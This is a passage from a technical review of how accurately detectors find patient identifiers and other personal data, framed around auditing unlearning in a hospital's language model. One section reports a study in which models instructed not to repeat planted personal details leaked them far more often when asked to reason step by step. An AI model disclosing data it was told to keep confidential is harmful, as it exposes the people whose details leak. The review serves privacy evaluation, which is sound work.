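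The gap between strict and relaxed matching scores shrinks when the developers and the human annotators follow the same guidelines. Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDeID Pipeline for Unstructured Electronic Health Record Text Notes*, trained and tested their models on Australian pathology reports from a single annotated collection. Their best language model had an F-measure of 0.937 under strict matching and 0.940 under relaxed matching.

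Fully contained matches are the right measure for removing identifiers from records, since half a surname left in the text can still identify somebody. A pooled partial match is enough for counting outputs that contain a leak, because a flag on part of "Lindqvist" still marks the output as one to check. But if a program then looks up the flagged string in a list of patients, the flag's exact boundaries matter.

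A scorer can also count single words instead of spans. In the San Francisco test, Philter missed six words of patients' names, all from one patient with a six-word name. The name appeared twice, and Philter removed three of its words each time. It therefore found half of the name when scored by words. It would get credit for both mentions if a partial match were enough, and for neither if a fully contained match were required. Word counts can also make a detector look worse than it is. More than half of the words that McMurry and colleagues' system missed were "of" in the name of a hospital.

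Recall pooled over all identifiers hides which types a detector finds. Retraining on local notes raised HIDE's pooled partial recall from 0.49 to 0.76 and MIST's from 0.46 to 0.70, but recall for patients' names stayed at 0.51 for MIST and fell from 0.54 to 0.51 for HIDE. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from dates and the names of healthcare units, which together make up 74% of the marked identifiers, while patients' names make up 4%. The readers had also marked general mentions such as "the clinic" and abbreviations such as "ER", and Ferrández and colleagues acknowledge that others might not count these as identifiers.

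### LLM-based detectors

The most useful recent comparison is *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, which tested four purpose-built tools and five LLMs on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from a group of hospitals in Oxford. Two clinicians had marked 17,496 identifying words in the records. Microsoft's Azure de-identification service had the best balance of recall (95.0%) and precision (92.8%). GPT-4, with ten worked examples in its prompt, had 92.4% recall and 87.4% precision. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller LLM, reached 99.0% recall, but only 7.7% of the words it removed were identifying.

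Microsoft provided its service for free and paid for the computing through a grant, but had no say in the design or analysis. The team ran the models in spring 2024, so current LLMs may well do better.

The Oxford team also adapted AnonCAT, one of the purpose-built tools, by training it on 365 of the hospitals' own records. This raised the share of phone numbers it found from 24% to 99%. It had missed most of them before because it did not recognize the format of the hospitals' internal extensions. But its recall for names, the identifiers that matter most, fell from 98% to 79%, possibly because the new training had overwritten some of the old.

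LLM-Anonymizer, an open-source tool that hospitals can run on their own computers, uses an LLM to list the patient's details in a letter and then deletes every matching string. With Llama 3 70B, it removed about 98% of the identifying characters in 100 letters from a hospital in Dresden, with a precision of 74%. The test covered only the patient's names, date of birth, address and identification number, a much shorter list than HIPAA's. The tool missed nothing in 81 of the 100 letters. Over three runs, the share it missed varied between 0.9% and 2.1%. This variation was not statistically significant, but an auditor comparing a model before and after unlearning would want to run such a detector more than once on each version.

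Maier and colleagues (2026) combined 13 detectors. The combination found almost all the names in German medical letters, but like Philter, it raised many false alarms.

### What the human readers miss

All these scores treat the human annotations as correct. Neamatullah and colleagues tested how accurate such annotations are by comparing individual clinicians' work with a reference built by several people and a high-sensitivity program. Single clinicians found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers, with a mean of 81%. Two clinicians together found 94% on average, and three found 98%.

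If clinicians missed items independently, two with a recall of 0.81 each would together find about 96% of them, and three would find more than 99%. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that people, like detectors, tend to miss some of the same items.

This affects the study's own result, because its 14 reviewers read about 130 notes each, which is roughly one reader per test note. If they found 81% of the remaining identifiers, the software missed about 96 instead of 78, and its recall was nearer 0.93 than 0.94. The promise of money may have made the reviewers more careful, in which case they found more than 81%.

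Readers in Oxford did much better. One clinician marked 98.6% of the words that a more senior colleague marked, and the senior colleague marked 96.7% of the words that the first clinician marked. Every disagreement arose because one of them had overlooked a word, and once both had seen it, they always agreed on whether it was identifying. By the capture-recapture formula, only about eight of some 17,500 identifying words escaped both readers, though the true number will be higher if the same words are easy for everyone to overlook. Identifiers were far more common in the Oxford records than in the nursing notes, which may have helped the readers stay alert.

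Two readers can agree on almost every word even when one of them misses identifying words, because most words in a note are plainly harmless. At San Francisco, a second reader who checked the first one's marks agreed on more than 99.99% of words but found 39 additional identifying words in every 500 notes. At that rate, a single reader would have left about 156 identifying words unmarked in the 2,000 test notes.

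If readers miss identifiers when marking the reference notes, the effect on a detector's score depends on why they missed them. Suppose a set of notes contains 1,000 identifiers, the readers mark 950, and the detector finds 931 of those, for a measured recall of 98%. If the readers missed the other 50 because they were tired, the detector should find about 98% of those too. The recall figure is then accurate, but the scorer counts 49 correct flags as false alarms. If the 50 are hard for anyone to recognise, such as initials or odd misspellings, the detector might find only 30 of them. True recall would then be 96.1%, with 39 misses, about twice the 19 counted in the test.

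The second case matters more for unlearning, because the leaks that remain afterwards are likely to be disguised. Having several people mark the reference, then running a detector to catch what they overlooked, protects better against errors from tiredness than against shared blind spots.

### How many identifiers a recall of 98% or 99% leaves

The 2014 competition's collection contains 28,867 identifiers, about 22 per record. A detector with 98% recall would leave 577 of them in the text, and one with 99% recall would leave 289. If misses fell at random, roughly 80% of the records would have no missed identifiers at 99% recall, and 64% at 98% recall. Misses tend to cluster, as they did with the patient who had a six-word name, so more records than this may have none, while a few have several.

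The number of missed identifiers grows with the size of the collection. Neamatullah and colleagues ran their software over about 220 million words of notes and reports. At the density they measured in nursing notes, that text would contain a little over a million identifiers. A recall of 99% would leave about 10,000 of them in place, a recall of 98% about 21,000, and their estimated recall of 94.3% about 59,000. More than half of the misses in their test were of kinds that HIPAA does not list, such as years and clinicians' names, but thousands of listed identifiers would still remain. The team released the cleaned notes only to selected researchers who had signed an agreement on their use.

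De-identification tests measure whether a detector misses few enough identifiers for a hospital to share its records. Counting leaks does not require recall that high, because an auditor can correct the count if the detector's recall is known and stable. However, a single score on hospital notes does not show whether recall is the same on two different models' output.

### Patients' names and the harm of a miss

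Most of these tests also provide little evidence of how well detectors find patients' names, which would be among the most serious things for the hospital's model to leak. Of the 6,901 names in the Oxford records, 31 belonged to patients or their relatives and the rest to healthcare staff. Even if a detector had found all 31, its true miss rate for such names could be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence). Neamatullah and colleagues' development notes had 54 patients' names, 20 of which the researchers had added. The software found them all, but its true miss rate could still be about 5%. An overall recall of 95% or 99% therefore mostly reflects how well detectors find dates, hospitals and doctors' names.

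Recall also doesn't measure how much harm a miss does. A scorer that counts words penalizes a missed "of" in a hospital's name as much as a missed patient surname. McMurry and colleagues partly dealt with this by reading every error. They found that their system had removed at least part of every patient's name, phone number and home address. A privacy officer learns more from that than from the 98% figure. Ferrández and colleagues set a recall target of 95% for patients' names and social security numbers, and 85% for everything else. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how much recall is enough.

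Text that annotators did not label also cannot count as a miss. Neamatullah and colleagues give the example of a note saying that a tornado blew away the patient's trailer on the night before Christmas. A search of the local news could reveal who the patient was, but the sentence contains no explicit identifier of the kind annotators mark, so a detector could leave it in the text and still have a recall of 100%.

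## Tests at other hospitals, on other kinds of text and on model output

Detectors usually miss more identifiers when the text differs from what their developers worked with, a difference called domain shift. Anyone who audits a language model faces some domain shift, because the detector's developers have almost never seen that model's output. Researchers have measured the effect most carefully by testing detectors developed on one hospital's notes on another hospital's.

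### From Stanford's notes to another hospital's

In *TIDE 2.0*, Posada, Datta and Desai (2026) built a detector called TIDE2-Sentry by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mark the identifiers in about 13,000 clinical notes and training a much smaller model to reproduce the marks. They tested it on 1,381 other notes from Stanford and on the 1,304 records of the 2014 i2b2 competition, which come from a different hospital group and contain nearly three times as many identifiers per note.

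Recall fell from 0.88 at Stanford to 0.77 on the i2b2 records, so the share of identifiers that the detector missed nearly doubled, from 12% to 23%. Precision hardly changed (0.89 and 0.87), so an auditor who checked only the flagged items would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

The table compares TIDE2-Sentry's recall on each type of identifier with that of AIMI v1 and six general open-source taggers. AIMI v1 is a detector for radiology reports that was also trained on the i2b2 records. The general taggers were trained on non-clinical or non-American text. Their column gives the highest recall that any of the six reached on each type, so no single tagger achieved all the figures in it.

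| Type | TIDE2-Sentry, Stanford | TIDE2-Sentry, i2b2 | AIMI v1, i2b2 | Best general tagger, Stanford | Best general tagger, i2b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (patients and doctors) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Dates | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Hospitals | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| ID numbers | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Phone numbers | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
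| Locations | 0.55 | 0.65 | no label | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Ages | 0.78 | 0.68 | no label | 0.88 | 0.75 |

TIDE2-Sentry's performance dropped most on hospital names, phone numbers and ID numbers. Posada and colleagues suspect that these types depend on local habits, such as a hospital's acronyms for its facilities and how it writes phone numbers. They did not examine the missed items to check this.

The other detectors' results suggest that the move from Stanford's records to i2b2's is only part of the explanation. The general taggers had no special knowledge of Stanford, yet the best of them also did much worse on hospital names and phone numbers in the i2b2 records than in Stanford's. AIMI v1, which was trained on those i2b2 records, found 87% of the hospital names and 94% of the phone numbers. These items seem hard for any detector not trained on similar ones. On ID numbers, however, the best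 general tagger did about equally well in both collections, while TIDE2-Sentry's recall dropped by 26 percentage points, as one would expect if it had learned Stanford's formats.

AIMI v1 found only 35% of the names in the i2b2 records, even though it was trained on that collection. Posada and colleagues do not explain why.

Across all identifier types, the six general taggers found 30% to 51% of the identifiers at Stanford and 18% to 48% in the i2b2 records. These figures understate the taggers' performance because the scorer required a detector to tell doctors from patients, and the taggers have a single label for people. Every doctor's name therefore counted as a miss, and doctors' names make up 25% of the identifiers at Stanford and 18% in i2b2. With doctors and patients pooled, the taggers found 44% to 81% of the names at Stanford and 40% to 82% in i2b2. The pooled figures are the right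 ones for an auditor who only wants to know whether an output contains a name.

The scoring rule affects the result too, as it did in Ferrández and colleagues' study of veterans' notes. Posada and colleagues count a flagged span as correct if it has the right type and if

characters in both spans / characters in either span ≥ 0.8.

Suppose the annotators marked "Lindqvist", which has nine characters, and the detector flagged "Mrs Lindqvist", which has thirteen. The ratio is 9 / 13, or 0.69, so the detector gets no credit. The two collections also follow different conventions. For example, the i2b2 annotators marked only the number in an age, while Stanford's also marked the unit. Posada and colleagues adjusted the i2b2 marks to fit Stanford's conventions, and chose the adjustments after seeing how they affected both collections. If the span boundaries are not adjusted, recall on the i2b2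 records is 0.69 instead of 0.77.

Looser scoring rules raise recall on both collections but do not remove the gap. If the ratio only has to reach 0.5, recall is 0.90 at Stanford and 0.82 on i2b2. If the scorer ignores types and measures the share of identifying characters that the detector flagged, recall is 0.99 at Stanford and 0.95 on i2b2. By that measure, the detector missed 5% of the identifying text in the i2b2 records, five times the share it missed at Stanford.

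The i2b2 identifiers are invented replacements for real ones, so a detector might do better or worse on the same hospital's original notes.

### How the mix of leaks changes recall

A before-and-after comparison needs recall to stay the same, but overall recall can change even when the detector is exactly as good at finding each type as before. Posada and colleagues write overall recall as

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …,

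where each w is one type's share of all the identifiers and each r is the recall for that type. Between Stanford and i2b2, the changes in the r values lowered R by 0.120, and the changes in the w values raised it by 0.008. Dates show why the shares matter. Recall for dates fell by only nine points, but dates make up 46% of the i2b2 identifiers, so they account for a third of the total drop.

The mix made little difference in that comparison, but it could matter a lot in an audit of unlearning, because unlearning may remove one type of identifier and leave another. Suppose 250 of the original model's outputs leak a patient's name and 250 leak only the name of a small clinic, and the detector has TIDE2-Sentry's recall on the i2b2 records: 0.79 for patients' names and 0.39 for hospitals. Ignoring false alarms, it flags about 295 of the 500. Unlearning then removes every patient's name and none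 of the clinics. The detector flags about 98 of the remaining 250, so the count falls by 67% although the number of leaks falls by half. The hospital can avoid this error by counting each type separately and correcting each count.

### What training on local notes repaired

Hospitals have long known that local examples can restore much of the lost recall. In *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems*, Lee, Dobbins and colleagues (2021) studied NeuroNER, an open-source neural network that was then among the best de-identification systems. They trained it on each of three i2b2 collections and tested it on all three, counting only exact span matches as correct.

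All three collections come from the same hospital group, Partners HealthCare, but they contain different kinds of notes. After training on discharge summaries from the 2006 collection, NeuroNER found 96% of the identifiers in other summaries from that collection, but only 57% in the 2014 records and 51% in psychiatric intake notes from 2016. A change in the kind of note can therefore reduce detection as much as a change of hospital. NeuroNER's results varied less when it was trained on the 2014 collection, which mixes several kinds of notes. It then found 94% of the identifiers in that collection's test records, 73% in the 2006 summaries and 80% in the psychiatric notes.

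The team then applied NeuroNER to 1,000 University of Washington notes of ten kinds, with the real identifiers still in them. A version trained on all three i2b2 collections found 78% to 79% of the identifiers in the test notes, while one trained on 800 local notes found 92%. Training on the i2b2 collections first and then on the local notes raised that by only half a percentage point.

The outside data did reduce the local annotation needed. Lee and colleagues estimate that a hospital must annotate about 300 of its own notes to reach an F-measure of 0.90 from scratch, but only 50 to 150 if it starts from a model already trained on other hospitals' notes. For social work notes, however, it took all 800 local training notes to get above 0.80. The team also tried two network designs meant to learn features common to all hospitals, but neither did better than ordinary training in most tests.

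*Performance of Automatic De-identification Across Different Note Types* (Dobbins, Wayne and colleagues, 2021), a companion study, gives the results by type of identifier. Replacing i2b2 training notes with local ones raised the F-measure from 0.40 to 0.83 for ID numbers and from 0.67 to 0.87 for contact details. Dates, which look much the same everywhere, improved only from 0.92 to 0.97. This pattern supports the Stanford team's suspicion about local formats. Radiology notes gained more than any other kind, from 0.70 to 0.98, because the i2b2 training data contained no radiology notes.

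For an auditor, the local text is the model's output. Annotated discharge notes would train a detector to recognize the hospital's phone extensions and clinic names, which a fine-tuned model may well reproduce, but not names that the model reproduces only partly or inaccurately.

### OpenAI Privacy Filter in its makers' tests and in other people's

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small detector that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It processes a text in one pass and gives each token either no label or one of eight, such as private person, private phone number or account number. In its announcement, OpenAI reports 98% recall and 94% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic texts in six languages.

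Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the detector without further training on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages and gives recall for nine. Recall was between 0.70 and 0.85 on the six benchmarks of general synthetic texts, customer-support messages, and medical and legal questions. It was 0.49 on financial documents, and 0.53 and 0.28 on two collections of news and encyclopaedic text.

Part of the gap between 98% and these figures comes from the unit of counting. One of the six benchmarks, which Uppala calls AI4Privacy, is the same PII-Masking-300k collection, and recall there was 0.85. OpenAI's headline figure counts tokens, while Uppala gives credit only for exact spans. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller evaluation, in which the F-measure falls from 0.960 for tokens to 0.926 for spans. Uppala's F-measure is 0.855,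 so the unit explains about a third of the difference. The rest may come from the texts, because Uppala used at most 2,000, or from the labels, because OpenAI's team first removed some obvious mistakes and left out types that Privacy Filter does not cover.

De Bourcy and colleagues found that some real identifiers in the collection had no label and that some labelled text was not personal data. To address the missing labels, they had GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, review every flagged span that had no label. It judged that about 10,000 of them should have been labelled. Human reviewers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with all of them. Leaving the roughly 10,000 spans out of the count raised precision from 0.940 to 0.968, but recall only from 0.980 to 0.981.

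The review looked only at text that Privacy Filter had already flagged, so it could hardly have changed recall. The calculation left out any identifier that both the annotation and the detector missed. The team also tried having GPT-5.4 review labelled spans that the detector had not flagged, but it agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time, so they made no corrections based on its review. Labels on text that is not personal data lower the measured recall, so they may account for part of the gap between the two tests.

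Disagreement about what counts as personal data also affects recall. OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to flag private individuals but not public figures. Uppala's encyclopaedic benchmark counts every person's name, so some of the names counted as misses may be correct decisions under OpenAI's policy. The news benchmark also counts organisations, for which Privacy Filter has no label. An auditor looking for leaks might prefer a detector that ignores public figures, since their names cause false alarms.

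Among the six types of personal data that Uppala compares, people's names have the lowest average F-measure, 0.40. Uppala lists separate scores for five collections, and the F-measure for names on these ranges from 0.39 to 0.80. False alarms also lower the F-measure, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the detector missed most of the names. In SPY, the collection of medical and legal questions, the annotators marked only details about the person asking, so the correctly recognised name of a doctor or relative counts as a false alarm. Precision on SPY was just over 0.31, while recall was above 0.81.

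Uppala reports an F-measure of 0.04 for names in Persian and 0.03 for names in Ukrainian. On synthetic texts, De Bourcy and colleagues found a recall of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.89 in Russian. The languages, texts and measures all differ, so it is unclear how much the script contributes to the low scores.

Recall also depends on the operating point, which is how much evidence the detector needs before it flags text. Privacy Filter has six adjustable settings for this, which make it more or less likely to start a span, continue one or leave text unmarked. Settings that flag more text find more identifiers but raise more false alarms. Neither evaluation reports recall over a range of settings, so they don't show how much of the remaining gap a different setting would close. An auditor should at least keep the settings fixed when comparing a model before and after unlearning.

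### Three recall figures for one detector

Three published tests of Privacy Filter on SPY allow a direct check on how far a figure depends on who does the testing. De Bourcy and colleagues report a recall of 0.80, counting tokens. Uppala reports 0.81 on the legal questions and 0.82 on the medical ones, counting exact spans. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, report 0.64 and 0.67, but they used only 100 documents of each kind and required the right type as well as the exact boundaries. They also make a competing detector, though nothing suggests that they treated Privacy Filter unfairly.

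The disagreement would change an audit's estimate of the total number of leaks. If a hospital had confirmed 150 leaks that Privacy Filter flagged, it would estimate a total of 183 leaks using a recall of 0.82, or 234 using a recall of 0.64.

Zaratiana and colleagues' own detector, GLiNER2-PII, takes a list of the types of personal data to look for along with the text, so users can add types without retraining it. They trained it on 4,910 synthetic texts in seven languages, covering 42 types. On SPY, it found 72% of the identifiers in the legal questions and 68% in the medical ones, while three other detectors from the same family found 31% to 43%. Its precision was about 0.35, and it tended to wrongly label ordinary nouns, companies and products as people. Zaratiana and colleagues avoided PII-Masking-300k because the developers of several public detectors had trained on part of it, which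 would make it an easy test for those detectors. De Bourcy and colleagues state that they did not train Privacy Filter on it.

In Uppala's test, OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o found more of the identifiers in this kind of text than Privacy Filter did, with a recall of 0.95 on the medical questions against 0.82. But on PII-Masking-300k, GPT-4o's F-measure was 0.54, against 0.86 for Privacy Filter. Uppala suggests that the model often failed to give the exact boundaries of an item.

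Training on examples from the benchmark itself greatly improved Privacy Filter, as training on local notes had improved NeuroNER. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training texts, it learned whose details the annotators had marked. Its recall rose from 0.80 to 0.96 and its precision from 0.41 to 0.96. Uppala had less success with XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model. On the medical questions, it needed about 1,000 labelled examples to outperform the untrained Privacy Filter, and with 3,592 its F-measure was still only 0.48. The two experiments counted in different units, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a hospital should not assume that a few hundred labelled examples will be enough to fix every detector.

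### Text that a language model wrote

All the hospital tests use notes that people wrote. A model's output can differ in ways that affect a detector. For example, it may contain less context. De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on short sentences in which a clue such as "my home landline number" came before the personal data, came after it or was missing. The table gives recall for four of the eight types and overall.

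| Type | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Phone number | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Date | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Account number | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| All eight types | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

This matters for leakage tests because the clue is often in the prompt. An auditor might type "Mrs Lindqvist's phone number is", and the model might answer with only digits. A detector that sees only the answer has to recognise a bare phone number, which Privacy Filter did in about a third of cases. The auditor could run the detector on the prompt and answer together and count only the flags in the answer. The auditor would need to do this both before and after unlearning, and it would not help if the unlearned model produced a number in the middle of unrelated text.

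Unusual formatting also lowers recall. In the same evaluation, Privacy Filter found 63% of items with odd spacing and 67% of those with digits written out as words.

*REDACT* reports a larger test, in which five detectors were run on 1,000 records written by an LLM. The records, such as emails, chat transcripts and support tickets, contained invented personal data. The best detector, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F-measure of 0.64 when any overlap with a span of the right type counted as a match. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had 0.60, Privacy Filter 0.51 and Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that combines rules with NER, 0.20. Requiring exact boundaries lowered Privacy Filter's score to 0.17 but Claude's only to 0.60. Current LLMs may well do better than the two in this test.

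The most useful result for unlearning is that Presidio found 23% of complete mentions but only 2% of incomplete ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a social security number. If an unlearning method turned every full name into an initial and a surname and changed nothing else, Presidio's count would fall by 91% at those rates, even though neighbours or colleagues could still recognise many of the people. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the incomplete mentions and Claude found 84%, so their counts would fall much less.

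*REDACT* still differs from a hospital's audit. An LLM wrote the records from detailed instructions and put an average of 24 identifiers in each, while a fine-tuned model's output may contain one real name among many invented ones. The benchmark also counts masks such as "[NAME]" as a kind of mention, but a leak detector should ignore them because they reveal nothing.

### Four detectors on reasoning traces

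In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on text in which language models had repeated personal data. They put invented details into the prompts of six models that were supposed not to repeat them. They then asked each model for the details, either directly or with a request to write out its reasoning step by step (a reasoning trace). Because they had supplied the details, they could find every exact repetition by known-secret matching.

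Asking the models to write out their reasoning step by step raised the average leak rate from 52% to 86%. Llama 3.3, for example, leaked a social security number in 4 of 100 tests with a direct question and in all 100 with step-by-step reasoning. The same models also wrote in different ways under the two styles of prompt.

The team tried four detectors on the output:

- Simple rules look for signs such as an @ for an email address, a colon for a device address or 12 to 19 digits for a credit card. There are no rules for names, sex, job titles or companies.
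- A lexical classifier gives each word a weight according to how common it is in the text and how rare elsewhere, and then decides whether the output as a whole contains personal data. The team trained it on 2,220 examples, half of them with the personal data deleted.
- GLiNER2, the general model from which Zaratiana and colleagues built GLiNER2-PII, searches for spans that match a list of types.
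- An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the output and decides whether it contains a leak. In early trials, the judge wrote long answers that repeated its instructions and could have leaked the data again, so the team restricted it to a fixed format.

No detector was best for every model and every permitted length of reasoning. Ahrend and colleagues recommend combining methods and adapting them to the style of the output. Unlearning changes a model's style as well as its knowledge, so in an audit, the detector that worked best on the original model may not work best on the unlearned one.

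Which detector counts as best also depends on how the team scored them. One of its measures is a weighted F-measure, in which mild types such as names have a weight of 1, medium ones such as phone numbers 3, and severe ones (credit card and social security numbers) 9. There are four mild types, five medium and two severe, so the weights total 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 37. A detector that missed every name would lose at most 1/37 of the possible score (less than 3%). That may suit a company that mainly fears fraud, but a hospital trying to remove patients' names would need separate results for names.

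The leaks in this experiment are also easier to define than those in an unlearned model. The personal data was in the prompt, so the models could repeat it without having memorized it in training, and the team counted only exact repetitions. A description such as "the only beekeeper in Holmwick" would not have counted as a leak.

### The output of unlearned models

None of these studies measures a detector's recall on the output of a model that has gone through unlearning. Li and colleagues came closer to the hospital's situation when they read 200 outputs for missed identifiers, but their model had not gone through unlearning.

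Recall could rise or fall after unlearning. A method that removed rare and oddly written identifiers first would leave the plain ones, and the detector would find a larger share of what remained. A method that suppressed full names but left initials, or separated phone numbers from the words that usually introduce them, would probably lower recall. The change could also differ between detectors, as it does between Presidio and Claude on incomplete mentions.

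## What detectors miss and what can be recovered from the remainder

A detector's recall after unlearning depends on which leaks remain, because its misses follow patterns. Detectors tend to miss initials, typing errors, local abbreviations and certain people's names, and they don't flag details they have no label for.

### Names and dates in unfamiliar forms

*MedDeID* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of how the form of a text affects detection. It compares two Dutch-language detectors of the same design, one trained on 4,470 annotated notes from Antwerp University Hospital and the other on 6,493 synthetic notes in deliberately varied formats. On 300 other notes from the hospital, the hospital-trained detector found 98.9% of the identifying characters and the synthetic-trained one found 96.1%. On 100 notes from a general practice, the synthetic-trained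 detector did better, finding 90.3% compared with 87.0%.

To see what each detector depended on, the team took 100 notes from each of three test sets (hospital, general practice and synthetic) and changed one feature at a time. They replaced names with other names, changed the capitalization, shortened full names to initials or a first name, rewrote dates in another format, or moved them to other years. The table shows the percentage-point change in recall for some of these comparisons. An asterisk marks a statistically significant loss.

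| Change | Test notes | Hospital-trained | Synthetic-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients' names | Hospital | −2.3 | +2.8 |
| Format of patients' names | Hospital | −2.5 | +14.5 |
| Format of patients' names | Synthetic | −19.2* | 0.0 |
| Format of staff names | Hospital | −6.8* | +2.9 |
| Capitals in patients' names | Synthetic | −6.0* | −0.6 |
| Capitals in staff names | Hospital | −1.5 | −3.8* |
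| Format of dates | General practice | +0.6 | −1.0* |
| Dates moved to other years | Hospital | −4.8* | −4.0* |
| Dates moved to other years | General practice | −7.8* | −4.1* |

Swapping one set of names for another made no significant difference to either detector, so neither relied much on particular names. The form of a name mattered more. The hospital-trained detector lost the most points when only initials remained, and the synthetic-trained detector lost the most when only a first name remained. Across all 27 comparisons, counting gains as zero, the average loss was 2.96 points for the hospital-trained detector and 1.25 for the synthetic-trained one.

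The largest loss, 19.2 points, came from changing the format of patients' names in synthetic notes. In the hospital's own notes, the hospital-trained detector lost only 2.5 points from the same change. It may still detect oddly formatted names when the rest of the note resembles its training data. But that comparison included only 40 patients' names, so the 2.5-point loss and the other detector's 14.5-point gain are both imprecise. Detections also counted only if the identifier was labelled correctly, so some of the losses may be names that the detector found but mislabelled, which would not matter for counting leaks.

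More surprisingly, rewriting dates in another format had little effect, but moving them to other years significantly lowered recall in five of six comparisons. The hospital-trained detector did worse as the years got earlier, so it had apparently learned to associate dates with certain years. A detector trained on recent notes could therefore miss dates that a language model has memorised from old records.

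An audit's result could therefore depend on a detector's training data as well as its design. If unlearning reduced full names to initials, the number of flags would probably fall further with the detector trained on hospital data than with the one trained on synthetic data.

### Typing errors and local shorthand

A typing error can also cause a detector to miss an ordinary identifier. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran Philter on 480 notes about glaucoma patients in Oregon, and two ophthalmologists then read every note. They found ten remaining identifiers: seven names of private clinics, one address and two mistyped dates, such as "1//2019". Philter relies partly on character patterns, and a date with no day does not fit the usual pattern.

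Misspelt words had the opposite effect, because Philter removes words it does not recognise. It deleted "udner" (a misspelling of "under"), "Ahmeds" (here a glaucoma operation) and "Siri" (Apple's assistant). On average, it removed 6.3 harmless words per note. Philter would therefore probably remove a misspelt surname, but a detector that recognises names by their resemblance to other names might miss it.

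Ten misses in 480 notes is a low rate, but recall cannot be calculated from it because Chen and colleagues did not count the identifiers that Philter removed. They had added their own institution's name to the list of words the tool always deletes, though no such list can cover every private clinic that a patient might mention.

Large language models also miss local shorthand. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested eight LLMs on 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. The best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 211 of them when its instructions listed only the 18 HIPAA categories. Of those 211, 61 (29%) were local identifiers, including 38 abbreviations of institutions' names, such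 as "TCH" for the hospital, and 15 names of buildings or facilities.

The team then added four categories to the instructions: staff names next to professional titles, pager numbers, institutions and their abbreviations, and buildings. Misses of local identifiers fell from 61 to 13 without retraining. The model could already recognise most of these items, but the earlier instructions had not listed them as identifiers. The improvement would probably be smaller on new notes, because the team chose the categories after studying the misses in these notes.

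How much such misses matter depends on who is doing the audit and how many patients share the missed name. A hospital that audits its own model already knows which hospital the notes come from, and "TCH" appears in the notes of very many patients. The name of a clinic that only a few patients visit reveals much more.

### Whose names detectors miss

Detectors are more likely to miss some people's names than others. For *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), Xiao, Pollard and colleagues measured this with 100 discharge notes from Beth Israel Lahey Health, a US hospital group. They filled the name positions in the notes with names from 16 sets. Each set contained 20 first names and 20 surnames associated with one gender, one racial or ethnic group, one level of popularity and one decade. This produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 name mentions. The surrounding text was the same for every set, so differences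 in recall between sets came from the names.

Nine detectors processed the notes. Their overall recall ranged from 0.63 for spaCy to 0.97 for flair, both general-purpose language tools. To measure unequal treatment, Xiao and colleagues used the average, over the groups, of

|recall for the group − recall for all the groups together|.

Across the four racial and ethnic groups (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic), this average was largest for NeuroNER, at 0.045. NeuroNER's overall recall was 0.94, so an average of that size can hide a large difference in misses. Suppose one group accounts for the whole shortfall. The groups are of equal size, so the differences above and below the overall recall must cancel out. That group's recall is then 4 × 0.045 / 2 = 0.09 below the overall recall, and the recall of each of the others is about 0.03 above it. The detector would miss 15% of the names in that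 group and 3% in the other three. NeuroNER did have very low recall for Asian names, so the true pattern may be close to this.

The commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google did better on White and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian ones. Rarity explains only part of the gap. Most detectors did worse on less popular names, but on average the nine detectors found the rarest White names more often than Asian names that were more common. Philter did almost equally well on the four groups, but it found only 79% of the names, and only 23% of what it flagged as names were names.

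Some names are hard to detect because they are also ordinary words. An Dizon and An Son had the lowest recall of the full names, and Cleveland Spikes had the fifth lowest. When the team compared only names with a second meaning, the gaps between groups remained, so double meanings do not explain the gaps either.

The surrounding text affects detection too. Most detectors did better when a name matched the gender the sentence implied, as "Emily" does after "Mrs". Recall was lower in long notes and in those that mentioned many different people. Two of the hardest notes contained long medication histories with names scattered among the entries and hardly any words to show they belonged to people. De Bourcy and colleagues found the same weakness when they removed the clues around personal data in short sentences.

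More varied training data reduced the gaps. When Xiao and colleagues trained spaCy further on 1,000 clinical notes filled with names from all 16 sets, its recall on other names from those sets rose from 0.62 to 0.95. Training it on the same kind of notes with only the most popular American names raised recall to 0.74. NeuroNER's recall rose from 0.95 to 0.98 with the varied names but fell to 0.87 with the popular ones. Developers who fill training notes with common names can make a detector worse at finding uncommon ones.

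The patients who ask a hospital to erase their data may not be typical of its patients. If 100 leaks all involve names that a detector finds 85% of the time, it will flag 85, and correcting for an average recall of 0.94 will raise the estimate to 90, which is only modestly too low. But in the example above, the audit is about five times as likely to miss the leaked name of a patient with such a name as that of a patient in one of the other groups.

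### Details without a label

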